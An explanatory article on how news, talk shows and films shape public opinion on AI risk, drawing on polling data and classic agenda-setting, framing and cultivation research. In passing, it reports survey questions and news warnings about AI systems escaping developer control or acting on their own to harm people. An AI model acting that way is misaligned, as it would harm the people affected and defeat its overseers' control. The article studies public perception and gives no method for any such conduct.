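# How general news and entertainment media shape public opinion on AI risk

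## What public opinion about AI risk consists of

Public opinion about AI risk is what people outside the field think about the harm that artificial intelligence might do. The harms range from lost jobs and fraud to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. One figure, such as the share of the public that worries about AI, is not enough to describe this opinion, though journalists often report it that way. A person can think extinction is likely and ignore it when voting, or worry about AI daily without wanting anything banned.

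Most people encounter the subject of AI risk through non-specialist mass media, meaning outlets and programmes made for a general audience: news, tabloids, cable and talk shows, film, television drama and popular podcasts. This includes soft news, which is entertainment-led programming, such as talk shows, with some coverage of public affairs. It excludes research papers and the technology press. The boundary is a little arbitrary, since a popular podcast can interview a researcher for three hours, but most of a general audience, unlike readers of specialist sources, was not looking for information about AI.

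General news and entertainment media matter more for subjects that people cannot check against their own experience, as shoppers can check a story about inflation against their receipts. People cannot check a forecast of extinction like this, and few have the training to judge technical arguments about whether a future system would escape control, so they depend on other people's accounts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of US adults from June and July, found that 76% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. But relying on the media for information does not prove that the media change people's minds, because people also talk to friends, follow their party and try chatbots themselves.

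### Salience, concern, belief and policy preference

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. The polling company Gallup (2026) measures it by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents must name AI unprompted and consider it more important than any other problem. In February 2026, according to Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*, 29% named government or poor leadership and 20% named immigration. Then the United States and Israel attacked Iran. By October, the war ranked with the economy and healthcare at the top of voters' priorities, according to a different Gallup question reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). The salience of AI could fall in such a year even if nobody became less worried about it.

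Other pollsters show people a list. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), likely voters picked the biggest issue facing the country from sixteen options, then the second biggest. A list reminds people of issues they would never have volunteered, so its percentages can't be compared directly with Gallup's. The length of the list also affects the results. Gizmodo reported a ranking in which AI was 29th of 39 issues, though it was rising faster than any other.

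Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue directly. Respondents don't have to rank AI against other issues, so they may be very worried about ten things at once. Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan research organisation, asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned than excited. That question covers every harm a respondent has in mind. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a much narrower question about how concerned people are that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

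Belief is what people take to be true or probable, such as how likely they think extinction is. It is easy to confuse with concern, but people can worry about something they know is very unlikely, as nervous flyers do about a crash. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, adds up Quinnipiac's two groups and writes that 73% of Americans "believe there is a risk" to human survival. Most of them probably do, but Quinnipiac did not ask them whether they believed that.

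Policy preferences are what people want done about AI risk. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, while 9% were against. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 68% said too little. How worried people are does not fully determine what they want done. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet the public wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

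Many respondents have not thought much about AI before the pollster asks, which weakens all four measures. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that AI is not "front of mind" for the general public. She said that on some questions around a fifth of people choose "not sure" when Pew offers that option. Without it, some of them would presumably pick another answer, which would look like an opinion in the results.

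### A worked example: the quarter of voters in the gap

The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Some 25% said extinction was likely but did not list AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both.

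| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said extinction from AI was likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not say so | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

The top-left cell shows that about 2% of all voters both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. If the two were unrelated, the expected figure would be 1.6%, which is 27% of the 6% who made AI a top issue. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. There could still be a real link, because rounding means the true overlap could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%. At the upper end, those who thought extinction likely would be more than twice as likely as others to make AI a top issue. Even then, about nine in ten of them ranked two other issues higher.

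The share of voters who think extinction is likely doesn't show how much AI risk affects their votes. Ranking issues doesn't measure worry either, so it doesn't establish the "don't care" in Jain's title. Each voter could choose only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent and has a sick parent may put AI third and still lose sleep over it.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and Yank-Jacobs fears that it would take a crisis to change that. Jain compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that ending it was unpopular, but the full political damage to Republicans appeared only after it happened. This explanation is plausible, but the figures fit others equally well. Voters may think extinction likely and doubt that any politician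 could prevent it. Or some of the 27% who answered "likely" in the six-minute survey may hold the belief very lightly. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would have to ask the same people how worried they are, how sure they are and what they think a government could do.

The 27% figure also depends on the threshold in the question. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten could honestly call that a moderate risk and still say that extinction is not likely. The polls were also three months apart, so news in between may explain part of the difference.

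### Probability samples and opt-in panels

In a probability sample, the pollster picks respondents at random from the population, so nobody can volunteer. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers. Ipsos recruits its KnowledgePanel, a standing pool of respondents, from the US Postal Service's file of delivery addresses, according to the methodology of an earlier AI poll (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2024).

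The Harvard Harris Poll (2026) for July surveyed 1,776 registered voters from opt-in panels, which anyone may join. It then weighted the answers, counting some respondents more and others less so that the sample matched the population on traits such as age, education and party. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster includes, so if people who sign up for online surveys are keener on technology than others of the same age and education, that bias remains.

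Careless or insincere answers also distort polls, especially when few people hold the view being measured. In one American opt-in poll that Roser cites, a fifth of respondents under 30 endorsed the claim that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same question to its probability panel, and only 3% of that age group did so. Opt-in polls may overstate rare views about AI in the same way.

The Argument's poll combines two recruitment methods that resemble probability sampling with one that does not. According to The Argument's *How our surveys work*, the firm Verasight reaches respondents by random text messages and random selection of addresses, but also by online targeting. Verasight accepts only validated registered voters and drops anyone who finishes in less than 30% of the median time, which should remove many careless respondents. The standard margin of error for 3,008 people, a little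 under two points, assumes a purely random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Agenda-setting, priming and framing

Researchers have names for three ways in which news can act on opinion.

Agenda-setting occurs when more coverage of an issue leads the public to rank it as more important. If Senate hearings on AI led every news bulletin for a month, more people might then name AI as the country's most important problem. They need not have learned anything or become more afraid, because the subject would come to mind more easily. McCombs and Shaw started this line of research with a 1972 study of the 1968 presidential election.

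Priming happens when coverage of an issue makes people use that issue as a standard for judging leaders or policies. After seeing the headline "President still has no plan on AI fraud", a reader who already thought the president was handling AI badly may give that more weight when judging the president overall. The reader's opinions of AI and of the president's record on it don't change. In survey data, this appears as a closer link between ratings of the president on AI and general approval of the president.

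Framing means stressing some aspects of an issue over others, so that audiences give those aspects more weight. For example, one newspaper might run the headline "AI bill would shield children from chatbots", while another covers the same bill under "AI bill would hand China the lead". Both give the bill the same amount of coverage, but the first paper's readers will tend to see it as a child protection measure and the second's as a matter of national rivalry.

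Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, distinguish framing from agenda-setting and priming by the psychology behind each. Agenda-setting and priming work through accessibility, or how readily an issue comes to mind. Framing works through applicability, which means the audience accepts that one idea bears on another, as when a news story leads readers to judge a tax by its effect on jobs. The audience needs some understanding of the second idea, from memory or from the story. Framing probably also requires more attention than agenda-setting, for which mere exposure may be enough. If they are right, a television playing in the background could make AI seem important without giving the viewer any particular view of it.

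Some critics of framing research object that many researchers compare stories containing different information, such as one about financial risks and one about social consequences, and call the difference in responses a framing effect. By the critics' stricter standard, that is ordinary persuasion. The looser usage is common, so it is worth checking whether the researchers behind any framing result changed the emphasis or added facts.

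### Why coverage and opinion can move together

If stories about dangerous AI double in a year and public worry rises over the same months, the stories may have caused the worry. Reverse causation is also possible, since editors may have noticed that readers were anxious and commissioned more such stories. Scheufele and Tewksbury cite a study by Zhou and Moy in which the public's own framing of an issue substantially influenced the news.

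A real event may also have increased both public worry and news coverage. Quinnipiac took its September poll after warnings about rogue AI agents, which could have had both effects. The event's influence is hard to separate from the media's because most people learn of such events through the media. A researcher needs to know whether the same event would have moved opinion less with half the coverage. The same difficulty arises with elite cues, which are signals from party leaders or other trusted figures about what position to take, because a senator's speech makes news and also influences the senator's followers.

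Comparisons between individuals are hard to interpret because people tend to choose media that fit the views they already hold (selective exposure), so an audience may have been worried about AI before seeing the coverage. Audiences may also differ in ways unrelated to news. In Annenberg's summer survey, 91% of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, against 53% of people who had not used it in the past month. Only 29% of the heavy users expected AI to affect the country badly, against 54% of the non-users. Comparing people who had heard a lot about AI with people who had heard little would therefore partly compare users with non-users, and could suggest that news about AI reduces worry even if it doesn't.

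Randomised experiments let chance decide who sees a story. The groups are therefore alike on average beforehand, and any later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the story. But the setting is artificial. Participants typically read one item they might never have chosen, with no rival story next to it, and answer questions minutes later. Such an experiment can show what effect a story can have on people who see it, but not how much effect the year's actual coverage had.

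Panel studies interview the same people repeatedly. Annenberg questioned the same 1,241 adults in February–March and June–July 2026. Among them, opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). Comparing the two full samples gave a similar rise of 11.8 points but a wider interval, 6.9 to 16.6, because that method doesn't use each person's earlier answer. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country showed no detectable change. A panel can therefore show one attitude changing while a related one stays stable. With good records of what people watched, it can also establish whether the exposure or the change came first. It cannot rule out the effects of other events between interviews. Media coverage might have turned people against data centres, but so might an electricity bill or a nearby building site.

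In a natural experiment, an accident determines who gets the coverage. A cable channel may reach one town years before the next for technical reasons, or a strike may shut one city's newspaper. The researcher then compares places that would otherwise have been alike, where people use real media in their ordinary lives. The comparison is valid only if the accident is unrelated to local opinion. Such accidents are hard to find for AI, because the big stories reach the whole country on the same day, leaving no town without coverage for comparison.

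## How coverage makes an issue seem important

The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". The first direct test of this agenda-setting claim, published in 1972, found only a correlation. Experimental evidence followed ten years later.

### Chapel Hill and the rival explanation

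In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw compared what voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important with what their news sources emphasised. They drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts and kept only people who had not firmly decided how to vote in the 1968 presidential election, presuming they would be most open to campaign news. Between 18 September and 6 October, they asked 100 people to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of five newspapers, two news magazines and two network evening bulletins, which supplied almost all of the town's political news.

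The voters' emphasis on the main issues had a correlation of 0.967 with the emphasis in major news stories and 0.979 with that in minor stories, where 1 would be a perfect match. These numbers are a bit less impressive than they look because the published tables name only five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights), so each correlation compares two short lists. The correlations also don't show whether the voters who read most about crime were the ones who named crime.

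McCombs and Shaw checked whether people had absorbed only the news about their favoured candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the priorities of the 45 respondents who leaned towards a candidate were closer to those in the news as a whole than to those in the news about their own side.

Editors and voters may both have been reacting to the same events, such as the Vietnam War. McCombs and Shaw answered that voters had almost no way of observing national politics except through the media, since even their conversations mostly relayed what somebody had read or watched. They also thought it unlikely that editors had matched their readers' interests, because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four was based in Chapel Hill.

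The second answer is better than the first. Even if voters learned about the war from the news, editors' choices may have added nothing to how important it seemed. A newspaper that covered every problem in proportion to its seriousness would produce the same correlation. McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting.

Researchers can separate the effect of coverage from the effect of events by studying periods when the two diverge. In *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), Funkhouser compared news coverage of the decade's major issues with public opinion and with the realities underlying those issues. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) summarises his result as substantial agreement between the amount and timing of press attention from 1960 to 1970 and the importance the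 public gave each problem. Coverage matched the underlying realities less closely. In a companion article, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (1973), Funkhouser concluded that prominent issues had not necessarily deserved attention when they received it.

This weakens the "same events" objection, because if opinion follows coverage even when coverage departs from events, the coverage must be affecting opinion. It doesn't eliminate the objection, because official statistics are a poor record of what alarms people. The crime rate can stay flat in a year with one horrifying murder, and that murder may affect editors and readers alike. A president who talks about an issue for months could also increase both coverage and public concern.

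### Altering the evening news

Iyengar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which news stories participants saw. They recruited residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut through classified advertisements, paid them $20 and told them the study was about how the public evaluates news programmes. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the first day. On each of the next four days, they came to a converted office at Yale and watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news. The researchers had cut stories from the middle of the recordings and inserted old ones from an archive. Participants answered the same questions again a day after the last viewing.

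In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, totalling 18 minutes, while a control group of 15 saw no defence stories. The first group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems beforehand and second, behind inflation, afterwards. The control group's ranking of defence didn't change. On an index from 4 to 20, the first group finished 0.90 points above what their initial answers predicted and the control group 0.79 below, a gap of about 1.7 points.

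The second experiment, in February 1981, had 44 participants in three groups, each of which saw repeated stories on defence, pollution or inflation. Pollution rose from fifth to second in importance among those who saw the pollution stories, and defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw the defence stories. Eight stories on inflation had no detectable effect.

These results are much better evidence of cause than anything from Chapel Hill, though the samples were tiny. They were effectively even smaller than the headcounts suggest, because whole viewing sessions of five to ten people were randomly assigned to a condition, and people who watch and chat together are not fully independent. The experiments also compared steady coverage with none, a bigger difference than viewers of real bulletins would normally see. The index combines ratings of a problem's importance with how much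 people cared about it, how often they discussed it and whether they wanted the government to do more, so some of the change may have been in concern or policy preference.

The altered newscasts also had a priming effect. In the second experiment, ratings of Jimmy Carter's record on defence correlated with ratings of his overall performance at 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories, against 0.53 among the rest. Inflation coverage had a similar effect (0.63 against 0.39), even though it had not made inflation seem any more important. News about an issue that people already consider most important may still affect how they judge a president.

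Participants who listed more objections to the stories, such as the viewer who found a report on toxic waste "overdone", tended to raise the importance they gave the problem by less (a correlation of −0.40). Viewers who remembered more of the stories did not change their priorities more. Political knowledge was the best predictor of objecting, which suggests that agenda-setting is strongest among people who know little about politics. It may also be strong for AI risk, if few viewers know enough to object.

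In their book *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder again found that issues with extended national coverage became more important to viewers. It is less clear how long such effects last, since the 1982 results show only that they last for a day.

### Real outlets, random weeks

*How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) describes an experiment using journalism that the public could come across. The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 for the main experiments and the rest for trial runs. Each time, the researchers chose one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, climate or water. Two to five outlets then agreed on a narrower subject within it and prepared articles in their usual way.

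The researchers next picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, and usually quiet, and randomly chose one for the articles to appear in. The other week served as the control. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, and counted Twitter posts on the whole policy area, not just on the articles' subject. Each treatment week had about three extra articles.

On the first day after publication, posts in the policy area rose by 19.4%. The effect then declined to near zero by the sixth day. King and colleagues counted 13,166 extra posts in total and reported this as a 62.7% increase, but that percentage compares a week of extra posts with the volume of one average day. Against the whole week's volume, the increase was 10.4%. That is still a lot for three articles in small outlets, and it was about the same among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and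 the regions of the country. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles, though the researchers could not tell whether people had changed their minds or different people had posted.

People can discuss an issue more without ranking it as more important. Someone can post about water without posting any less about immigration, but in a poll on the most important problem, water can rise only if another issue falls. People also post about things because they are funny or infuriating. King and colleagues note that a new episode of the television drama *Scandal* set off about a hundred times as much activity on Twitter as their articles, although presumably few viewers considered it an important national issue.

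The number of extra people who posted was also small, about 3,300 on the first day, or roughly one American in 100,000. Even if all of them had come to see the issue as the most important one, no national poll would have detected the change. The experiment is strong evidence that coverage causes public discussion. That discussion might make an issue seem important to people who never saw the original articles, but the experiment did not test this.

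Changing what people know or discuss doesn't automatically change what they want. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, on four experiments with between 3,251 and 4,296 participants each. The topics were crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Whether participants read a true or a false story had a large effect on their factual knowledge but approximately no effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term. The experiments compared true news with false news, rather than more coverage with less, so they didn't test agenda-setting. But the results fit Cohen's remark that the press has trouble telling people what to think.

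### Issues that people meet in daily life

In 1978, Harold Zucker argued that the news would have less influence on how important people consider an issue when they experience it directly. He called such issues obtrusive. Inflation is one example, while a distant war is unobtrusive for most people.

The failure of the inflation stories in New Haven fits this argument, but it also fits the explanation that Iyengar and colleagues prefer. Participants gave inflation an average importance score of 18.5 out of 20 at the start, so the score had hardly any room to rise. The two explanations are difficult to separate because problems that hurt many people directly tend to rank near the top already. A good test would need an issue that people encounter every day but rank low, such as potholes.

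AI used to be an unobtrusive issue for nearly everyone. Now many people use chatbots, and some have seen AI take over part of their job or have a data centre going up nearby. They can form a view of those things without news coverage. Extinction and an AI system escaping its developers' control remain unobtrusive. By Zucker's reasoning, coverage should influence the salience of those risks more than that of AI in the workplace. Polls that list "AI" as a single issue combine the two kinds of concern.

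This inference comes from research on other subjects, and people's daily use of AI may complicate it. Someone who has found a chatbot helpful every day for a year may discount a story about rogue AI, while someone who has been badly misled by one may be more likely to believe it. People may treat either experience as good evidence about extinction, though neither is.

Inflation may already have ranked too high for coverage to raise it further. AI has room to rise, since only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put it among their top two issues. But even if coverage doubled that share, AI could still rank well below problems that affect people's finances every month.

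### Fragmented audiences

Most of the classic evidence comes from a time when Americans had a few television networks that carried much the same news. Bennett and Iyengar (2008), in *A New Era of Minimal Effects?*, argued that agenda-setting research had continued as if this were still true. By then, Iyengar was questioning whether the effects he had found in New Haven would still be visible outside the laboratory.

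Bennett and Iyengar argue that cable television and the internet make a shared national agenda less likely. In their account, people with far more to choose from choose what they like, so audiences split up. Those who like politics can follow it all day, and those who don't can avoid the news entirely, where once they might have sat through a bulletin while waiting for the next programme (some may still get a little from soft news). Americans who do follow the news increasingly pick outlets that suit their party, and those outlets may cover different issues. Selective exposure also makes media effects harder to measure. *The Shifting Foundations of Political Communication*, their later reply to critics, again bases the argument on self-selected audiences.

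The news may have stopped influencing the people who see it, or it may influence them as much as ever but in different directions. Suppose one person listens to a podcast about AI and extinction every week, while a neighbour hears only about immigration. Each may adopt their source's priorities, and the national ranking of issues would barely change.

*Not (Yet) a New Era of Minimal Effects* (Shehata and Strömbäck, 2013) tested both predictions during the 2010 Swedish election. The researchers questioned a panel of 1,612 people in mid-August and again just after the vote in September, and asked a parallel panel of 982 people a different question. Most earlier researchers had drawn a new sample for each survey instead of questioning the same people again (Strömbäck and Kiousis, 2010, *A New Look at Agenda-Setting Effects*). Shehata and Strömbäck also coded 1,158 political stories from the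 last three weeks of the campaign in four newspapers and three television news programmes.

For the country as a whole, the results were mixed. The four most covered issues were unemployment, health insurance, immigration and education. On a seven-point scale, the importance of health insurance rose from 5.26 to 5.52 and that of immigration from 4.75 to 5.02. The importance of education and unemployment did not change, even though unemployment was the most covered issue. Shehata and Strömbäck suggest this was because unemployment was already at the top and people knew about it from their own lives, the same two reasons that could explain the inflation result. When respondents named the most important issue in their own words, the share naming taxes, which received little coverage, fell from 9.5% to 3.4%.

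To find effects on individuals, the researchers estimated each person's exposure to an issue by multiplying how often they used each outlet by the share of its stories on that issue, and adding the results. People with more exposure to coverage of health insurance, immigration, education and the environment came to see those issues as more important, even after the researchers controlled for earlier answers, political interest and position on the left–right scale. Party leanings mattered mainly for issues with less coverage.

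The individual effects were small. For immigration, which made up 8.8% of coverage, the estimate implies that following one typical outlet every day, rather than none, raised the issue's perceived importance by about 0.06 points on the seven-point scale. Following all seven every day would have raised it by about 0.43. The results also fit the theory only partly. The environment got about as much coverage as crime and health care, but of the three, exposure had a detectable effect only for the environment.

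Still, the effects had not disappeared, although the stronger version of Bennett and Iyengar's argument predicts that they would. They were weaker among people who regularly used several online news sources, which supports a milder version. Sweden was also a favourable place to look for them, because it had public service channels with large, mixed audiences and no openly partisan television. Shehata and Strömbäck chose it partly because it was so unlike the United States. Their results are a good reason not to generalise from America to everywhere else, but much weaker evidence that Bennett and Iyengar were wrong about America.

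Evidence from studies covering longer periods is mixed on whether the media's agenda-setting influence has weakened. *Still an Agenda Setter*, an analysis of 12 issues in Sweden from 1992 to 2014, found very little evidence that traditional news media had lost influence. *A Matter of Perspective?* used surveys from the German elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017 to test the agenda-setting hypothesis in twenty ways. All twenty tests supported it. The effects on individuals were significantly weaker at the later elections, though the decline was not steady. Agenda-setting probably still happens, but more weakly in some places than it used to.

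### Who put AI on the Swedish agenda

These researchers all study the effects of coverage, but someone has to get an issue into the news first. An earlier study found that Swedish voters had followed the views of party representatives on computers and robotics. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) asked whether politicians were also leading the debate on AI before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

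Researchers searched a Swedish newspaper archive for opinion pieces from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318, of which 74 were really about AI. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided these up and recorded whether each article's core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete problems, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, while long-term risks were hypothetical or existential.

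| Authors' affiliation | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Politics | 0 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 | 74 |

The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, most of all for short-term risk. No politician wrote about long-term risk. (The published breakdown by author and type of risk doesn't quite match the totals for each group, so small differences between groups mean little.)

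Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics rather than politicians are leading the debate. Academics were the largest group of authors, but they wrote well under half of the pieces. The count also covers more than two decades, so it can't show that academics took over when ChatGPT appeared. Only one person classified each text, and opinion pages may differ from news pages, which have more space and different gatekeepers. The researchers did not measure whether readers came to rank AI as more important, so their evidence concerns the step before agenda-setting.

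That step depended on very few people in the case of long-term risk. None of the computer scientists in the sample focused on it, and one mathematician wrote four of the eleven pieces.

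## What films, television drama and talk shows change

Many more people watch television to relax than read newspaper opinion pages, and they may learn about AI risk incidentally, such as when a talk show host mentions a rogue chatbot between celebrity interviews. Years of similar programmes may also gradually shape how viewers see the world, an effect called cultivation. Someone who has seen many films about robots turning on their makers may come to expect real robots to do the same. A single film could also have an agenda-setting effect if it drew enough attention to start weeks of national discussion about its subject.

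If people learn about AI risk incidentally from entertainment, some who avoid the news should still know about it. Cultivation should produce a difference between heavy and light viewers, and the effect of a single film should appear as a change between the weeks before and after its release.

### Talk shows and people who avoid the news

In *War and Entertainment*, the political scientist Matthew Baum explains incidental learning by what people gain and give up when they choose a programme. Someone bored by politics won't sit through a news bulletin, because that means giving up half an hour of something more enjoyable. But if *Entertainment Tonight* leads with a missile strike, the same person learns about it while being entertained. This works for wars but not for most bills in Congress, because producers of soft news want stories with violence, heroism, scandal or an obvious villain.

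Baum's main example is the American missile attack on sites in Afghanistan and Sudan in August 1998, three days after President Clinton testified about his alleged affair with Monica Lewinsky. In the following week, twelve soft news programmes ran 46 stories about the attack, and 35 of them mentioned *Wag the Dog*, a film in which a president stages a fake war to distract the public from a sex scandal. The three network evening bulletins mentioned the film or Lewinsky in only 11 of their 69 stories. Soft news viewers therefore heard about the same event as network news viewers but were encouraged to think about it differently.

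In one poll, 60% of people who had not finished high school believed the scandal had influenced Clinton's decision "a great deal", compared with 31% of graduates. Baum suggests that soft news contributed to this, since less educated people watch more of it. They may also have already trusted Clinton less, and the poll can't separate the two explanations.

*Sex, Lies, and War* (Baum, 2002) compared people's media habits with the attention they paid to several foreign crises. It found that soft news drew the attention of people otherwise uninvolved in politics, which narrowed the gap in attention between them and everyone else. The study was observational, with no random assignment.

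People can pay attention to an issue without learning much about it. *Any Good News in Soft News?* (Prior, 2003) tested whether people who ranked a news format highly knew more than others with similar education and political interest. In February and March 2002, 2,358 randomly selected Americans ranked eight news formats, two of them soft (talk shows and "infotainment" about celebrities). They also answered eleven factual questions about political scandals, the war on terrorism and ordinary politics.

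Five of the 22 tests (two soft formats on eleven questions each) showed a significant gain, while chance alone would produce about one. For example, fans of talk shows were more likely to know that Pakistan borders Afghanistan. But people who preferred national television news did better on all seven questions about scandals and the war. They even knew more than others about a congressman's alleged affair with a flight attendant, a topic on which infotainment fans might be expected to do best. The audience for soft formats was also smaller than the debate suggested. About 5% of respondents liked a soft format best, and a third actively disliked at least one.

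Prior found that soft news taught viewers few facts, though he measured which formats people liked, not what they had watched. In *Soft News and Political Knowledge*, Baum (2003) asked whether Prior had shown that viewers don't learn from soft news or had only failed to find evidence that they do. Viewers can forget the details of a story and still keep the impression it left. *Circling the Wagons* reports that soft news emphasizes possible bad outcomes more than traditional news does and quotes fewer knowledgeable sources. It links this style to distrust of an active foreign policy, particularly among people who follow politics least.

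Stories about rogue AI have a villain and drama, so they suit soft news much better than the details of a safety standard. If Baum is right, talk shows could make people who avoid the news aware of AI risk, and perhaps uneasy about it, without teaching them much about how a system might escape control or what a government could do.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. According to *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), about 100 million people watched, including more than half of American adults. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons obtained copies in advance and organised viewing parties, while conservatives warned of mass hysteria. Both sides expected the film to change opinion, and several teams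 of researchers were ready to measure whether it did.

Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reports a nationwide telephone survey on the evening of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before it and 418 after. Adams found no change in support for a mutual freeze, opposition to unilateral disarmament, or beliefs about how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. Samples of this size could have missed a shift of four or five points, but not the collapse in support for nuclear weapons that conservatives feared.

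The only significant change favoured President Reagan, whom the film's critics had expected it to damage. The share of respondents who would not name either Reagan or Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, as more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from nearly 47% before the broadcast to 58% afterwards. One possible reason is that Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film and presented it as an argument for the administration's existing policy. The researchers also tested many attitudes, so one surprising result deserves some caution.

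Overpeck notes that as many as eight in ten Americans already backed the nuclear freeze in 1982, so support had little room to grow. Viewers also interpreted the film to fit what they already thought. In a television programme that followed two politically active families, the supporters of nuclear deterrence dismissed the film as propaganda, while the supporters of a freeze saw it as a slap in the face to the complacent.

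For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the television film *The Day After* was broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them. They gave themselves less chance of surviving one, had less desire to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

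Many of these changes also occurred among people who hadn't seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the controversy around the film, which had filled newspapers and magazines for weeks. That would also help explain why Adams found so little change. His "before" group had already been exposed to most of the publicity by the evening of the broadcast, so his survey measured only what the film itself added. The two surveys also asked about different things. Adams focused on policy and the likelihood of war, while the largest changes in the household survey were in salience, feelings and a sense of powerlessness.

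The one direct test of agenda-setting was Miller and Quarles's *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting* (1984). They interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film and 232 afterwards, and asked whether people intended to watch, to help separate the film's effect from the interests of those who chose it. They concluded that watching caused people to name nuclear issues as a primary concern. But it made no difference to how important people considered nuclear war when comparing it with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad. With only 92 people in the first group, neither result is very secure. If they hold, they suggest that the film brought nuclear war to mind without raising its importance relative to other problems.

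There is little evidence on how long the effects lasted. Overpeck describes high school students in New York and Chicago who discussed the film six months later. One expected the nuclear issue to be a major factor in their first vote and thought the film was part of the reason. Another called it a "flop" that his friends had tired of within days. There is no sign that the film started a new period of fear. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, notes that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982, the year before the broadcast.

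A more ambitious claim is that the film changed history. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) features an interview with the producer and academic David Craig, whose book on the subject is subtitled *How "The Day After" Helped End the Cold War*. The film could have had this effect without changing public opinion, because Reagan watched it. He wrote in his memoirs that it left him "greatly depressed". Yet he went on deploying missiles in Europe and ordered faster work on missile defence, and Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. A film might still matter by influencing one powerful viewer, which surveys could not detect.

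### *The Day After Tomorrow*

Researchers in several countries studied *The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood disaster film released in May 2004, in which global warming shuts down an ocean current and brings on a new ice age within days. The film badly exaggerated the science, which makes it a useful comparison for stories about killer robots.

For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed a national sample of Americans. Howell's paper on a later climate film, *The Age of Stupid*, reviews his study along with two from Britain, one from Germany and one from Japan. The American and British studies found more concern about climate change among viewers, but Leiserowitz estimated that only about a tenth of American adults saw *The Day After Tomorrow* in cinemas. If the film made an extra 10% of its audience worried about the climate, the national figure would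 rise by one percentage point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

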